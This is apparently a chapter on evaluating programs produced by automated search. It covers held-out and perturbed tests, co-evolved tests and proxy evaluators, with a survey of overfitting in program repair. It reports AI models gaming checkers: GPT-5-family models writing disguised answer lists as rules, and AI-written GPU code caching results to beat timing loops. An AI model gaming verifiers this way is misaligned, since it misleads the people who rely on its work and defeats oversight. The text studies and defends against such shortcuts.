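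A third set of tests is useful when several runs each produce a winner. Reporting the best of their held-out results would overstate that program's quality, just as keeping the best search score does. The company should use the third set to choose among the winners, as AIRA2 does, and run only the chosen program on the held-out suite. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (Patterson, Neumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a similar workflow for comparing learning algorithms, in which researchers use one set of runs to choose each algorithm's settings and new runs to compare the chosen versions.

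The final candidate is scored only once, but that score can combine several measurements. Gallego timed each program in three repetitions of ten runs and took the median, which reduces timing noise without giving the search any information.

### Fixed or fresh tests

During the search, the evaluator can draw new tests in every round or use the same ones, which makes scores easier to compare. Suppose packing scores vary from list to list with a standard deviation of five points, while the difference between two similar programs on the same list has a standard deviation of one point. If both programs pack the same 25 lists, the standard error of the average difference is $1/\sqrt{25} = 0.2$ points. If each program packs its own 25 lists, the standard error is $5\sqrt{2/25} \approx 1.4$ points, which would hide a real improvement of one point.

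A candidate can learn to recognise fixed tests. Fresh tests prevent this, but a worse candidate may then win because it drew easier ones. An evaluator can avoid both problems by drawing new tests each round and scoring the incumbent and the challenger on the same ones. This doubles the number of runs, and scores from different rounds are no longer directly comparable.

Genetic programming systems often compromise by scoring each generation on a different random subset of a fixed pool. All programs in a generation get the same tests, so comparisons between them are fair. With 50 lists a generation from a pool of 1,000, a program that had memorised one generation's lists would encounter only two or three of them in the next, on average. But after 100 generations, more than 99% of the pool's lists will have influenced the search, so the held-out lists must come from outside the pool.

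Google Cloud recommends fixing the random seeds during an AlphaEvolve search and validating the winners afterwards on held-out data. A seed is the number from which a computer generates its random choices, so fixing it gives every candidate the same tests. These measures are meant to stop programs from exploiting the evaluator, for instance through rounding errors or leaked test data. Fixed seeds stop a program from scoring higher because it happened to get easier tests, but they do nothing about leaked data and make the tests easier to recognise, so the held-out data has to protect against memorised answers. Google Cloud also suggests running each program twice on the same input to see whether the output changes, and treating a run that finishes in microseconds as a sign of a hard-coded answer.

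Repeating an input can let a program save results from one run and reuse them in the next. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark for GPU programs, times each program in a loop, and some AI-written programs exploited the repetition in this way. Such a program would pass Google Cloud's check because its output stays the same. To prevent such reuse, SOL-ExecBench tests correctness on several randomised inputs and clears the GPU's cache before each timed run.

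Random variation in the evaluator can also make a search reject good candidates. GEPA, one of the systems Cheng and colleagues tested, first tries each program on a small batch of tests and rejects it if it does not improve. In a network simulation with randomly varying start times, GEPA rejected 89–97% of proposals, and noise probably accounted for some of those rejections. Cheng and colleagues recommend scoring a candidate several times and taking the median. They also found that cloud scheduling programs did worse on new workloads when the search used a single pattern of machine availability, and that a more varied set of patterns reduced the problem.

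### Open, secret and meta-generalised evaluations

The designer of a candidate may know a great deal about the source of fresh tests. *Generalized Domains for Empirical Evaluations in Reinforcement Learning*, by Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, argues for problem generators whose parameters specify the variations that a learner should be able to handle. Whiteson and colleagues' 2011 paper defines a generalised environment as a pair $G = \langle \Theta, \mu \rangle$, where $\Theta$ is a set of environments and $\mu$ gives the probability of each. It describes three ways of using a generalised environment.

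In an open methodology, the designer knows $G$ and may draw any number of environments from it while developing the candidate. The evaluator then draws new ones for the test. The courier company would publish its parcel generator and test the finished program on newly generated lists. Memorising particular lists doesn't help a program, and researchers can compare programs developed years apart because the generator stays public. However, the designer can fit the candidate to the generator, which causes uncertainty overfitting if real parcels differ from generated ones.

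In a secret methodology, the designer receives a fixed set of sample environments but never learns $G$, the distribution they were drawn from. The evaluator tests the candidate on other environments drawn from $G$. Nobody has to write $G$ down, so the company could use real orders and keep some of them back for the test.

A third party has to run the evaluation, because a designer who ran it would need the information that is meant to stay hidden from them. Whiteson and colleagues consider this practical for competitions, where an organiser can keep the tests secret until every entry is in. They think it is probably unworkable for comparisons over many years, because the tests would have to stay secret throughout. Automated search makes it easier to hide the tests in one respect, since a program can run without access to the test files. But the person who writes the task description and adjusts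 the search between runs is also a designer, and may unintentionally pass on what they know about the tests.

A meta-generalised methodology removes the need for secrecy by making the distribution itself uncertain. The evaluator has a distribution $H = \langle \Gamma, \tau \rangle$, where $\Gamma$ is a set of generalised environments and $\tau$ gives their probabilities. For the packing task, each depot could have its own mix of parcels:

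1. Draw a depot at random from $\Gamma$, according to $\tau$.
2. Draw several days of orders from that depot, and let the packing program handle them in sequence.
3. Repeat with other depots, and combine the scores.

The program can learn a depot's mix on Monday and use it on Tuesday. Drawing a new depot every day would produce the same parcels overall but remove that opportunity, so the two levels cannot be merged into one distribution. The designer knows $H$ and can still fit the program to it. The method may also need too many trials to be practical, in which case Whiteson and colleagues suggest the secret version.

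They tried out their approach on tile coding, a technique that divides the range of each observed quantity, such as a car's position, into tiles and learns a value for each. Tile coding normally needs to know the range in advance. If the assumed range is too wide, most tiles go unused and the rest are too coarse. The experiment compared three families of agents:

- Adaptive agents started without a range and stretched their tiles as new values appeared.
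- Baseline agents used one range wide enough for every environment.
- "Cheater" agents received the correct range for each environment.

The researchers created the environments by randomising Mountain Car and two other standard problems. They added random noise to the movements and rescaled, shifted or distorted the observations. After the tuning described earlier, the adaptive agents did significantly better than the baseline agents in new environments for all three problems, and roughly matched the cheaters.

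An evaluation on a single environment could not have shown this benefit, because a designer could find the right range by trial and error and build it in. Whiteson and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the environments to favour adaptation, so the result shows that a varied test can reward a useful ability that a single environment would not reveal. The researchers did not set out to measure how much overfitting the method prevents.

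Varied tests also make it harder to combine scores. If the company averages the number of wasted crates over all its lists, the longest lists will dominate the average. Whiteson and colleagues suggest comparing candidates by how often one beats another on the same environment. When they pooled their three problems, this method chose an agent that won significantly more often than it lost against the adaptive agent with the best average score.

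### What held-out levels showed about game-playing agents

In most early work on deep reinforcement learning, researchers trained and tested agents on the same games. From 2018, they used level generators to find out how much those agents had memorised. A generator turns each seed into a different level, so a researcher can reserve some seeds for training and others for testing.

In mazes of this kind, Zhang and colleagues trained agents to collect objects with positive rewards and avoid those with negative ones. The maximum reward was always 2.1. In another version, each object's reward in the training mazes changed sign with 50% probability. Agents could not learn a general rule from these mazes, so any success in training came from memorising them. The table gives the average rewards of the best three agents that used a convolutional network, a standard design for images, in the simplest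 type of maze.

| Training mazes | Normal rewards: training | Normal rewards: new mazes | Random rewards: training | Random rewards: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.1 | −0.1 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 1.2 | 2.1 | −0.6 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | −0.1 |
| 10,000 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

With normal rewards, all four groups scored perfectly in training, even though the agents trained on ten mazes had learned nothing that helped in new ones. With random rewards, the agents could still memorise about 1,000 mazes almost perfectly.

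At the time, researchers often tried to detect memorisation by adding randomness to the training levels, such as starting the agent in a random place or sometimes repeating its previous action instead of the one it chose. Zhang and colleagues found that overfitted agents kept their high scores under both changes. Such changes catch a program that replays a fixed sequence of moves, but a network that has memorised a maze can recover from a small disturbance. Only new mazes reliably exposed the overfitting. In *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), agents trained on a single level of a Zelda-like game scored close to the maximum on that level, but often scored worse than random play on others.

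In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) measured how many training levels an agent needs to do well on new ones. They created CoinRun, a game where a character must get past obstacles to reach a coin. Agents with a small network overfitted substantially with fewer than 4,000 training levels and still overfitted noticeably with 16,000. A larger network did better on new levels at every training set size. In a separate maze game, a gap between training and test scores remained at 20,000 levels. CoinRun's coin is always at the far right in both training and test levels, so the test levels could not distinguish an agent that looks for the coin from one that just runs right.

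Procgen extended the method to 16 games, including CoinRun. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, found that closing the gap between training and test performance could take as many as 10,000 training levels. OpenAI's *Procgen Benchmark* reports that agents begin to do well on new levels after training on 500 to 1,000. The standard test trains on 500 levels, or 200 in an easier version, so that differences between algorithms are clear.

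In another Procgen experiment, agents played the levels in the same order every time, as in many commercial video games. They became competent at the first several levels in most of the games and appeared to be making progress. When the researchers randomised the order, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the games in general.

Researchers still use these protocols. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) trains on levels 0 to 199 of each Procgen game and tests on levels from 200 onwards. *Leveraging weights signals* (2025) trains CoinRun agents on 20 levels and tests them on 500 new ones, to study whether a network's weights can predict how well it generalises.

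Goldie, Whiteson and colleagues have since applied the idea to AI agents that invent machine learning algorithms. They used one language model to improve the instructions given to another over 30 rounds, guided by scores on each task's held-out data sets. Because the search used those scores, the data sets were not truly held out from it. The final comparison therefore used other tasks, some from areas of machine learning that the search had not included.

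Instructions developed on 30 different tasks worked better than instructions developed on one task 30 times. On the held-out data sets of new tasks in familiar areas, the agents' Elo rating, a measure based on pairwise comparisons, rose from 965 to 1,067. In unfamiliar areas it rose from 983 to 1,024, but the confidence intervals overlap. Ratings on the data sets that the agents had used to develop their algorithms showed no steady trend, so an evaluation without held-out data would have missed the benefit of more varied tasks.

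## How are adversarially perturbed tests made, and what do they add?

Evaluators perturb tests to expose shortcuts. The simplest perturbations are fixed changes, such as renaming the objects in a problem. The most elaborate come from a second search, which looks for tests that the candidates fail. The evaluator always has to know the correct answer to the changed test, which is often the hardest part.

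### A sorting routine that loses items

Suppose a search produces this routine for sorting a list of numbers:

1. If the list is empty, return it.
2. Otherwise, take the first number as the pivot.
3. Sort the numbers smaller than the pivot by this same method, and do the same for the numbers larger than it.
4. Return the sorted smaller numbers, then the pivot, then the sorted larger numbers.

The visible suite contains an empty list, the list 3, 1, 2 and the list 5, 4, 9, 1. The routine sorts all three correctly, but step 3 drops a second number equal to the pivot because that number is neither smaller nor larger than the pivot. The table shows four ways to change the test 3, 1, 2.

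| Change | New input | Correct output | Routine's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reorder the items | 2, 3, 1 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Add 10 to every item | 13, 11, 12 | 11, 12, 13 | 11, 12, 13 |
| Reverse every sign | −3, −1, −2 | −3, −2, −1 | −3, −2, −1 |
| Repeat an item | 3, 1, 2, 1 | 1, 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 |

Only the last change exposes the fault. The others would expose other faults, such as a stored answer for the list 3, 1, 2. In each row, the correct output follows from the original answer by a simple rule. For example, repeating an item in the input should add one more copy of it to the output, next to the first. Software engineers call such a rule a metamorphic relation. With it, an evaluator can check a changed test without a correct sorting program.

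A held-out suite could easily miss this fault. If it consists of random lists of five whole numbers between 1 and a million, only about one list in 100,000 contains a repeat. A thousand such lists would have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault, and a 95% chance would take about 300,000. Users who sort ages or prices would run into the fault immediately. Perturbing the tests by repeating an item makes up for this gap in the test generator, but only if somebody thinks of doing it.

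### Average and worst-case scores

The two kinds of test estimate different quantities. Let $s(c,x)$ be candidate $c$'s score on test $x$, and let $D$ be the target distribution. A held-out sample $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from $D$ estimates the candidate's average score:

$$J(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[s(c,x)\big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s(c,x_i)$$

Now let $P(x)$ be the set of permitted versions of test $x$, including $x$ itself. A perturbed suite estimates how well the candidate does on the worst version of each test:

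$$W(c) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\Big[\min_{x' \in P(x)} s(c,x')\Big] \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{x' \in A_i} s(c,x'_{\phantom{i}})$$

Here $A_i$ is the set of versions of $x_i$ that the evaluator tries. If $D$ is the generator of five-number lists and $P$ allows repeated items, the faulty routine scores about 0.99999 on average but 0 in the worst case, because every list has a version that the routine gets wrong.

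Estimates of the average can be too high or too low, and they become more accurate at a known rate as $N$ grows. For each test, the worst-case estimate can only be too high, because even after a thousand passes the evaluator may not have tried the version that the candidate fails. A single failure proves that a candidate is imperfect, but trying more versions improves the worst-case estimate only if they include one on which the candidate does worse.

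The worst-case score also depends heavily on $P$, which can be too narrow to expose shortcuts or so broad that the score penalises harmless specialisation. Which score matters more depends on how harmful a failure would be. A good average score may be enough for a packing program that occasionally wastes a crate, but not for a program that sometimes loses a customer's records.

### Changes with a known answer

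Renaming is one of the easiest perturbations to make, because it changes nothing that a sound solution should use. Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, applied it to puzzles in which a language model is given descriptions of several trains and must write a logical rule for which ones travel east. A sound rule might be that a train goes east if it has a red car. A model can also list the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east, and so on. A checker that only tests whether the rule predicts the right directions for the given trains accepts both.

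The evaluator therefore checks each rule twice, first on the original puzzle and then on a copy with new names for the trains and cars but the same colours, lengths and directions. The rule about red cars passes both checks, while the list fails the second because "train 0" no longer exists. The model writes its rule before the renaming and never receives the new names.

Helff and colleagues found no such lists in the outputs of GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 or the Ministral models, but did find them in those of the GPT-5 family and Olmo 3, which were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic checker. GPT-5-mini produced none at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and 84 at high. Across all models, 40 of the shortcuts came from the ten easier levels of the benchmark and 458 from the ten harder ones. Some were disguised as rules, such as one stating that a train goes east if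 it has car 0_1 or any of several other named cars.

These models differ in many ways besides their training, so the comparison alone cannot identify the cause. The researchers therefore ran a controlled experiment, training two copies of one model and changing only the checker that supplied the reward. With the ordinary checker, scores on original and renamed puzzles diverged partway through training, and the gap kept growing. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero. However, renaming only defeats shortcuts that use names. A rule that listed each eastbound train by the colours and lengths of its cars could pass both checks and still be useless for new trains.

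Other perturbations change the answer in a predictable way. GSM-Symbolic, published by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2025, applied this to GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. One of its templates is a question about how long a cook needs to peel and sauté some food. If the cook peels $a$ items per minute and sautés $b$ items in $t$ minutes, then $n$ items take $n/a + (n/b) \times t$ minutes. With $a = 6$, $b = 30$, $t = 10$ and $n = 90$, the answer is 45 minutes. The names and foods can also vary, and $n$ must be a multiple of both $a$ and $b$ so that both divisions give whole numbers. Two successors from 2025, FinChain and EngTrace, use similar templates for finance and engineering.

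Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote templates for 100 problems and generated 50 variants of each. All 25 language models they tested did worse on the variants, which they took as a sign that the models did not truly reason. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test on 20 of the models, using a statistical analysis that did not treat the 50 variants of a problem as independent. Only eight models showed a significant change, without correcting for the number of models tested.

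Długosz and colleagues also found that the variants contained larger numbers than the original problems. For half of the eight models, the change in score was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers. The perturbation had preserved the logic of each problem but made the arithmetic harder, so a lower score did not necessarily indicate memorisation. Having the model write a short program, and letting the computer do the arithmetic, can help separate these two causes. For the model phi-2, this removed the difference between original and changed problems. For two others, they found no explanation except patterns learned from the training data. The models were all fairly small and are now old, but the problem applies to any perturbed suite. A fair comparison needs changed tests that are no harder than the originals for a solver that takes no shortcuts.

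### Harder inputs and a reference solution

When no simple rule gives the new answer, a trusted program can compute it. EvalPlus, a testing framework from 2023, did this to add tests to HumanEval, a standard set of Python programming problems. A language model wrote unusual inputs for each problem, and an automatic mutator produced many variations on them, for example by changing a number or repeating an item in a list. Each problem's reference solution supplied the correct outputs. The result, HumanEval+, has about 80 times as many tests as the original, and it lowered the measured success rates of language models by up to 28.9%.

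*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check on tests that a language model writes during training. For each test, the model supplies an input and the output it expects. The evaluator runs the reference solution on the input and discards the test if the run fails or the test repeats another one. If the expected output is wrong, the evaluator replaces it with the reference solution's output.

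One of their examples resembles the faulty sorting routine. The task is to find every set of three numbers in a list that add up to zero, without reporting the same set twice. A candidate program passed all the tests that people had written and all those that the model wrote before training. During training, the model began to write lists with many repeated numbers, such as −2, 1, 1, 1, 1. The program failed on these because it did not handle duplicate sets properly.

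### When nobody knows the right answer

Program repair rarely has a reference solution, since a correct program would make the repair unnecessary. Test generators for existing software therefore often run the current program and record its output as the correct answer. This works well for detecting whether a later change breaks something, but if the current program is faulty, the generator records its wrong answers as correct.

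Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2017), in *Test Case Generation for Program Repair*, illustrate this with a calculator that adds two numbers unless the first is , when it subtracts the second from it. For the inputs 5 and 5, a generator creates a test that correctly expects 10. For 10 and 8, it creates a test that expects 2, the faulty calculator's output. Any correct repair must fail that test, so a repair tool required to pass every generated test can never fix the calculator.

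They tried two ways around this on 224 real faults from Defects4J, a collection of bugs in Java programs. With jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, they let the tool find several patches that passed the original tests, then chose the one that failed the fewest generated tests. With Nopol, which turns tests into logical constraints and solves them to construct a patch, they added the generated tests to the constraints but discarded any that contradicted the human-written tests. In both cases, the generated tests often led to a different patch but rarely turned a wrong patch into a correct one.

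A follow-up by the same group explains why. Yu, Martinez and colleagues (2018), in *Alleviating Patch Overfitting with Automatic Test Generation*, separate two faults that an overfitted patch can have:

- An incomplete fix leaves the program wrong on some of the inputs that the original bug affected. A patch that corrects the calculator only for 10 plus 3 is an example.
- A regression breaks the program on inputs that it used to handle correctly.

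Generated tests can prevent regressions, because the recorded answers are correct wherever the original program was correct. With Nopol, they reduced regressions for 16 of the 19 bugs where they occurred. They did little for incomplete fixes, because the recorded answers are wrong on the inputs those fixes miss. Discarding generated tests that contradict the handwritten ones removes only some of the wrong answers, since a wrong answer for one input may not contradict handwritten tests of other inputs.

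GenProg's empty-list repair was partly a regression, because the original program had sorted some lists correctly. Tests that recorded those correct outputs would have rejected the repair.

Other methods check programs without specifying the full answer. Yu and colleagues describe the tool Opad, which generates unusual inputs and rejects patches that crash or misuse memory. No sound program should do either, but a program can also be wrong without crashing. In *ACE* (2026), a language model writes test inputs without expected outputs, and the system judges the inputs by how a group of candidate programs behave on them. If two programs give different outputs for the same input, at least one is wrong, but a mistake shared by all the candidates goes undetected.

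### Searching for a candidate's failures

The changes described so far are mostly the same for every candidate. An evaluator can also search for versions that a particular candidate gets wrong, which brings the estimated score closer to the worst-case score $W(c)$. Random sampling from a template, as in GSM-Symbolic, mainly measures the average score over all versions.

Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, built such a search for language models, using the templates from GSM-Symbolic and its two successors. A pass or fail result gives a search little guidance, because a version the model nearly failed gets the same result as one it solved easily. They therefore measure how unusual the model's response is compared with its correct responses to 200 other versions of the same problem.

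A model represents each response internally as a long list of numbers. If $h$ is this list for the new response, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance for the correct ones, the difficulty score is

$$d = (h-\mu)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

A high score means that the response is far from the usual correct ones. For one of the Llama models, a wrong answer to a GSM-Symbolic problem scored higher than a right answer about 80% of the time. A simpler measure that compares only the text of the responses reached 78%, so this kind of search may not need access to the candidate's internals.

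Each round of the search works as follows:

1. Take the hardest versions found so far and change one detail at a time, such as a name or a number. Add some random versions to avoid getting stuck.
2. Estimate the difficulty of every new version cheaply, from its wording alone.
3. Choose 16 versions, mostly the ones with the highest estimates, and run the model on them.
4. Keep the 16 hardest versions found so far for the next round.

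After six rounds, an eight-billion-parameter Llama model failed every version the search had kept for a typical problem. The researchers then compared all the versions the search had examined with the same number of random ones. Relative to the original problems, a smaller Llama model's accuracy fell by 17.6% on the versions from the search and by 9.7% on the random ones. The accuracy of Qwen-2.5-72B, a much larger model, fell by 9.0% and 2.2% respectively, so random sampling had made it look almost unaffected by the changes.

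Even the searched figures are averages over everything the search examined, so they lie between an average-case and a worst-case score. A search for difficult versions will also favour awkward arithmetic if the model finds that hard, which raises the question Długosz and colleagues asked about GSM-Symbolic. Many of the errors at medium difficulty were slips in arithmetic. A failure found this way proves that the candidate is unreliable, but someone has to examine the failure to find out whether a shortcut caused it.

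The failures are also useful for training. Mondorf and colleagues trained the eight-billion-parameter model on versions it had failed, then tested it on problems from templates kept out of training. Its accuracy rose from 69.3% to 72.9% after training on the easiest third of the failures, and to 83.0% after training on the hardest third.

### Tests that evolve with the candidates

Once candidates improve, old failures stop being informative and the evaluator has to find new ones. Co-evolution automates this by running two searches at once, one for candidates that pass the tests and one for tests that the candidates fail.

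Hillis (1990), in *Co-evolving parasites improve simulated evolution as an optimization procedure*, tried this on sorting networks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of steps, each of which compares the items at two positions in a list and swaps them if they are out of order. The aim was to sort 16 items in as few steps as possible. The best network known, from 1969, had 60 steps.

In the first version, a population of 65,536 networks evolved against random test lists. After a few generations, nearly all the networks sorted most of the lists, so the tests no longer distinguished good networks from mediocre ones. The population also tended to settle on a few imperfect designs. The best network had 65 steps.

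In the second version, Hillis added a population of tests. Each test was a set of 10 to 20 lists, scored by how many of them the network it faced failed to sort. When one imperfect design became common, tests that exposed its weakness scored well and spread, which favoured other designs. The best network had 61 steps. Hillis reports that runs with evolving tests were consistently better and faster, though he gives no statistics beyond the best result of each method.

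Sorting networks are unusual because their worst case can be known exactly. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones sorts every possible list, so a network with 16 inputs needs only $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ tests. The evolving tests could guide the search, and this complete set could check the result. Most programs have no such set, and testing on zeros and ones is not enough for sorting programs in general.

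Recent systems use language models for both roles. *RM-RF* (2026) describes two of them. In UTRL, one model learns to write tests that expose another model's bugs, while CURE trains a code writer and a test writer together without any correct reference code. Wang and colleagues trained two copies of the same model in opposite roles. The code writer's reward rises with the share of tests its program passes. The test writer's reward is

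$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}V + \tfrac{1}{2}\cdot\tfrac{1}{2}\,(p_{\text{old}} - p_{\text{new}} + 1),$$

where $V$ is the share of its tests that are valid, $p_{\text{old}}$ is the program's pass rate on stored tests from earlier rounds and $p_{\text{new}}$ is its pass rate on the new ones. The test writer therefore gains by writing valid tests that are harder than the stored ones. When the researchers rewarded only difficulty, training became unstable. When they rewarded only validity, the tests became trivial.

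The code writer and the test writer are separate models because a single model doing both jobs can write easy tests that its own code will pass. Earlier systems prevented this by hiding the code from the test writer, which made the tests more generic. With two opposed models, the test writer can safely read the code and target its weak points. In the smallest version, the code writer solved 72.7% of HumanEval+ problems after training with the full method, 71.2% after training on human-written tests, and 68.7% when the test writer could not read its code.

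The overall gains were smaller. Across three benchmarks, the smallest code writer averaged 56.95% with co-evolved tests and 56.23% with human-written ones. A new code writer trained on fixed tests from an already trained test writer averaged 56.75%. Most of the small advantage over human-written tests therefore seems to come from having better tests rather than from changing them as the code writer improves.

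Co-evolution can stall if either the candidates or the tests get too far ahead. If the candidates all fail or all pass every test, they have the same score and the search has no basis for choosing between them. Researchers call this disengagement. *Learning lessons from the common cold* (2002) proposes rewarding tests that defeat a moderate share of the candidates over tests that defeat all of them. The comparison is with a parasite, which soon runs out of hosts if it kills them all. The method helped in a simple model and gave promising results on sorting networks.

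Evolving the tests alongside the programs can also produce a cycle. For example, if the tests concentrate on lists with repeated items, sorting programs may adapt with a change that breaks them on negative numbers. Tests with negative numbers then take over, tests with repeats die out, and programs that drop repeated items can return. Each generation does well on the current tests, but the programs never become reliable. Even without a cycle, candidates may resist only the attacks they have already met, as happened with Go programs trained against known attacks.

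Storing old tests reduces this problem. Wang and colleagues keep a list of tests that the code writer has failed and include them in later rounds. Without this list, the smallest model's result on HumanEval+ fell from 72.7% to 69.7%. However, their system deletes a stored test once the code writer passes it, so a bug that returns may go unnoticed until the test writer finds it again. Keeping the passed tests would take more computing time but would catch such bugs when they return.

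Scores against evolving tests are hard to interpret, because a candidate that keeps passing half of them may be improving as fast as the tests get harder or not improving at all. The tests are also no longer held out, because their results guide the search, which can then overfit to them. Wang and colleagues therefore measured their results on separate benchmarks that were not used in training.

### Evolving the evaluator itself

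In some fields, a single real test can take hours or days, so a search relies on a faster approximation, or proxy, to score most candidates. In *Janus*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a proxy to predict how brightly variants of a fluorescent protein glow, using variants close to the natural protein. A search guided by this fixed proxy moved further and further from those variants, and the predicted score rose to about 5.6 while the measured brightness fell to about 2.9.

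Janus lets the proxies evolve along with the candidates but keeps the real evaluator fixed. A language model writes both as programs, and the system repeats these steps:

1. Create new candidates by modifying ones that have passed the real evaluator.
2. Score the new candidates with several proxies, giving more weight to proxies that have recently made good recommendations for similar candidates.
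3. Send a few candidates to the real evaluator, chosen for a high predicted score, for disagreement among the proxies or for being unlike earlier candidates. Now and then, send one that the proxies have not ranked at all.
4. Let a candidate into the population only if the real evaluator finds it valid.
5. Use the real results to adjust the proxies and to select among new ones.

A proxy scores well if it identifies the best candidates, even if it predicts the rest poorly. The researchers compared Janus with a similar search that evolved only the candidates and sent each one to the real evaluator. The table shows how many real evaluations each method needed to reach 99% of the simpler search's final improvement.

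| Task | Candidates only | Janus |
|---|---|---|
| Fast battery charging | 82 | 32 |
| Managing network queues | 222 | 100 |
| Separating wavelengths of light on a chip | 48 | 40 |
| Controlling a chemical reactor | 15 | 3 |
| Delivering perishable goods | 29 | 5 |

The average saving was 59.1%, and Janus also had the better final result on all five tasks, averaged over three runs. When the researchers stopped the proxies from evolving, the final improvement fell by 13% on the network task and 34% on the optical one. A candidate that exploits a proxy gains no lasting advantage in this design, because the real evaluator determines the final result. But in all five tasks, the evaluator that Liu and colleagues call "real" is a simulation, and Janus offers no protection against candidates that exploit the simulation's flaws.

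Evolving objectives give less clear results when there is no fixed real evaluator to correct them. In *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026) searched for programs that solve large logic puzzles. Language models wrote 42 scoring rules, and the system ranked candidates by a weighted vote that gave more weight to rules that agreed with the others. At the largest puzzle size, the leading program needed less than 1/38 as many steps as a tuned standard method.

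A fixed scoring rule chosen by experts, however, led to an even faster program in one run. A second run with the same rule got no further than puzzles with 640 variables, compared with 2,560 in the first. The fixed rule could also overrate programs, because it predicted performance on large puzzles from results on smaller ones. It ranked a program tested only on puzzles of up to 320 variables second out of 414. The vote ranked that program 172nd, because other rules gave credit only for large puzzles that a program had actually solved. Voting can remove the errors of a single rule but not those that most rules share, and shared errors are a real risk when one language model writes all the rules.

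*MEMENTO* (Sygkounas, Aregbede and colleagues, 2026) evolves the evaluator and freezes it before the main search begins. It searches for programs that control robots through long tasks, such as the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where success or failure alone gives too little guidance. Language models write several evaluators, apply them to recordings of one initial control program and vote for the best. In their experiments, searches with unevolved evaluators solved neither of the two types of task. Freezing the evaluator keeps scores comparable and prevents the two searches from continually adapting to each other. But the evaluator is developed only on the first program's behaviour, so it may have weaknesses that only later programs reveal. The researchers therefore also measured actual task success, including on arrangements of objects and rooms that the search had not used.

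## How often do held-out tests expose overfitted programs?

Researchers have found that from a fifth to more than nine-tenths of the programs that pass a search's own tests are wrong, or no better than before, in other conditions. The share depends on the task, the strength of the tests and what counts as a failure. Automated program repair has the longest record of such findings.

### Program repair before language models

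In 2015, Smith and colleagues ran repair tools on small programs written by students. The tools used one set of tests, and the researchers judged the resulting patches on a second, independently developed set. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that patches did better on the second set when the first set was stronger. Novice programmers' own fixes also overfitted, and trimming a patch to its essential changes did not solve the problem.

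In the same year, Qi and colleagues re-examined archived patches from three earlier tools. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (Ye, Martinez and Monperrus, 2019) gives the share of overfitted patches as 92% to 98%, depending on the tool. Some patches had not properly passed even the original tests, because the test scripts were faulty. Wu and colleagues describe scripts that checked only a weak substitute for the correct output. When the program under repair was the interpreter for the PHP language, the patched interpreter was used to help check its own test results.

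Larger programs gave less extreme but still poor results. Motwani (2021), in *High-Quality Automated Program Repair*, reports a study of four tools, including GenProg, on 357 real faults from five large Java projects. The tools used the developers' own tests, and Motwani evaluated the patches with independent suites generated to cover every method the developers had changed to fix the fault. Depending on the tool, only 13.8% to 41.6% of the patches passed every independent test. A patch counted as a failure if it failed even one test, but most failing patches were probably not close to correct, since patches typically broke more functionality than they repaired.

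Larger test suites led to better patches, and suites that covered more of the code led to worse ones, but both effects were extremely small. Who wrote the tests mattered more, as the tools usually produced better patches from human-written tests than from generated ones.

One reason for such high failure rates is that, among patches that pass the tests, wrong ones far outnumber correct ones. Long and Rinard found a difference of orders of magnitude in the patches available to two repair tools. If only one in 200 passing patches were correct, a tool that tried patches in random order and stopped at the first one that passed would return a correct patch 0.5% of the time. A tool that can make more kinds of change may do even worse, because it will probably find more wrong patches first. In Long and Rinard's experiments, enlarging the set of possible patches reduced the number of correct repairs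 that such tools found.

Held-out tests also miss some overfitted patches. Ye and colleagues measured how many, using 638 patches from 14 repair tools that other researchers had already judged by hand. They generated about 4.5 million tests, using the human-written fixes as the reference. Of the 381 patches that the earlier researchers had called overfitted, 274 (72%) failed these tests. If the same detection rate applied elsewhere and 30% of a tool's patches failed, about 42% would be overfitted.

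The tests also rejected 16 of the 257 patches that researchers had judged correct. Ten of these were in fact overfitted, which the manual review had missed. The other six were false alarms, some because the generator had produced inputs that the program was never meant to accept, and others because the human-written fix had quirks that a correct patch did not need to copy.

The detection rate depends heavily on how the tests work. DiffTGen, an earlier method that compares only output values, identified 143 of the same 381 patches. Ye and colleagues also counted differences in the errors a program raises, which partly explains their higher figure. The two methods also differed in other ways, including how long test generation ran.

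### Repairs by language models

Much of the recent evidence comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real problem reports from Python projects. A repair system receives a report and the project's code, and writes a patch. The benchmark then runs tests that the developers wrote when they fixed the problem. Repair systems never receive these tests, so many generate their own from the report and use them to choose or revise a patch.

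*Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* (Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues, 2025) measured how often patches that passed generated tests failed the hidden ones. The study used 449 tasks and two language models, with one existing system to write the patches and another to write the tests. If a patch failed its generated test, the model could revise either the patch or the test, for up to 15 rounds.

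| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Passed generated tests before revision | 229 | 176 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 50 (21.8%) | 58 (33.0%) |
| Passed generated tests after revision | 251 | 198 |
| Of these, failed hidden tests | 64 (25.5%) | 71 (35.9%) |

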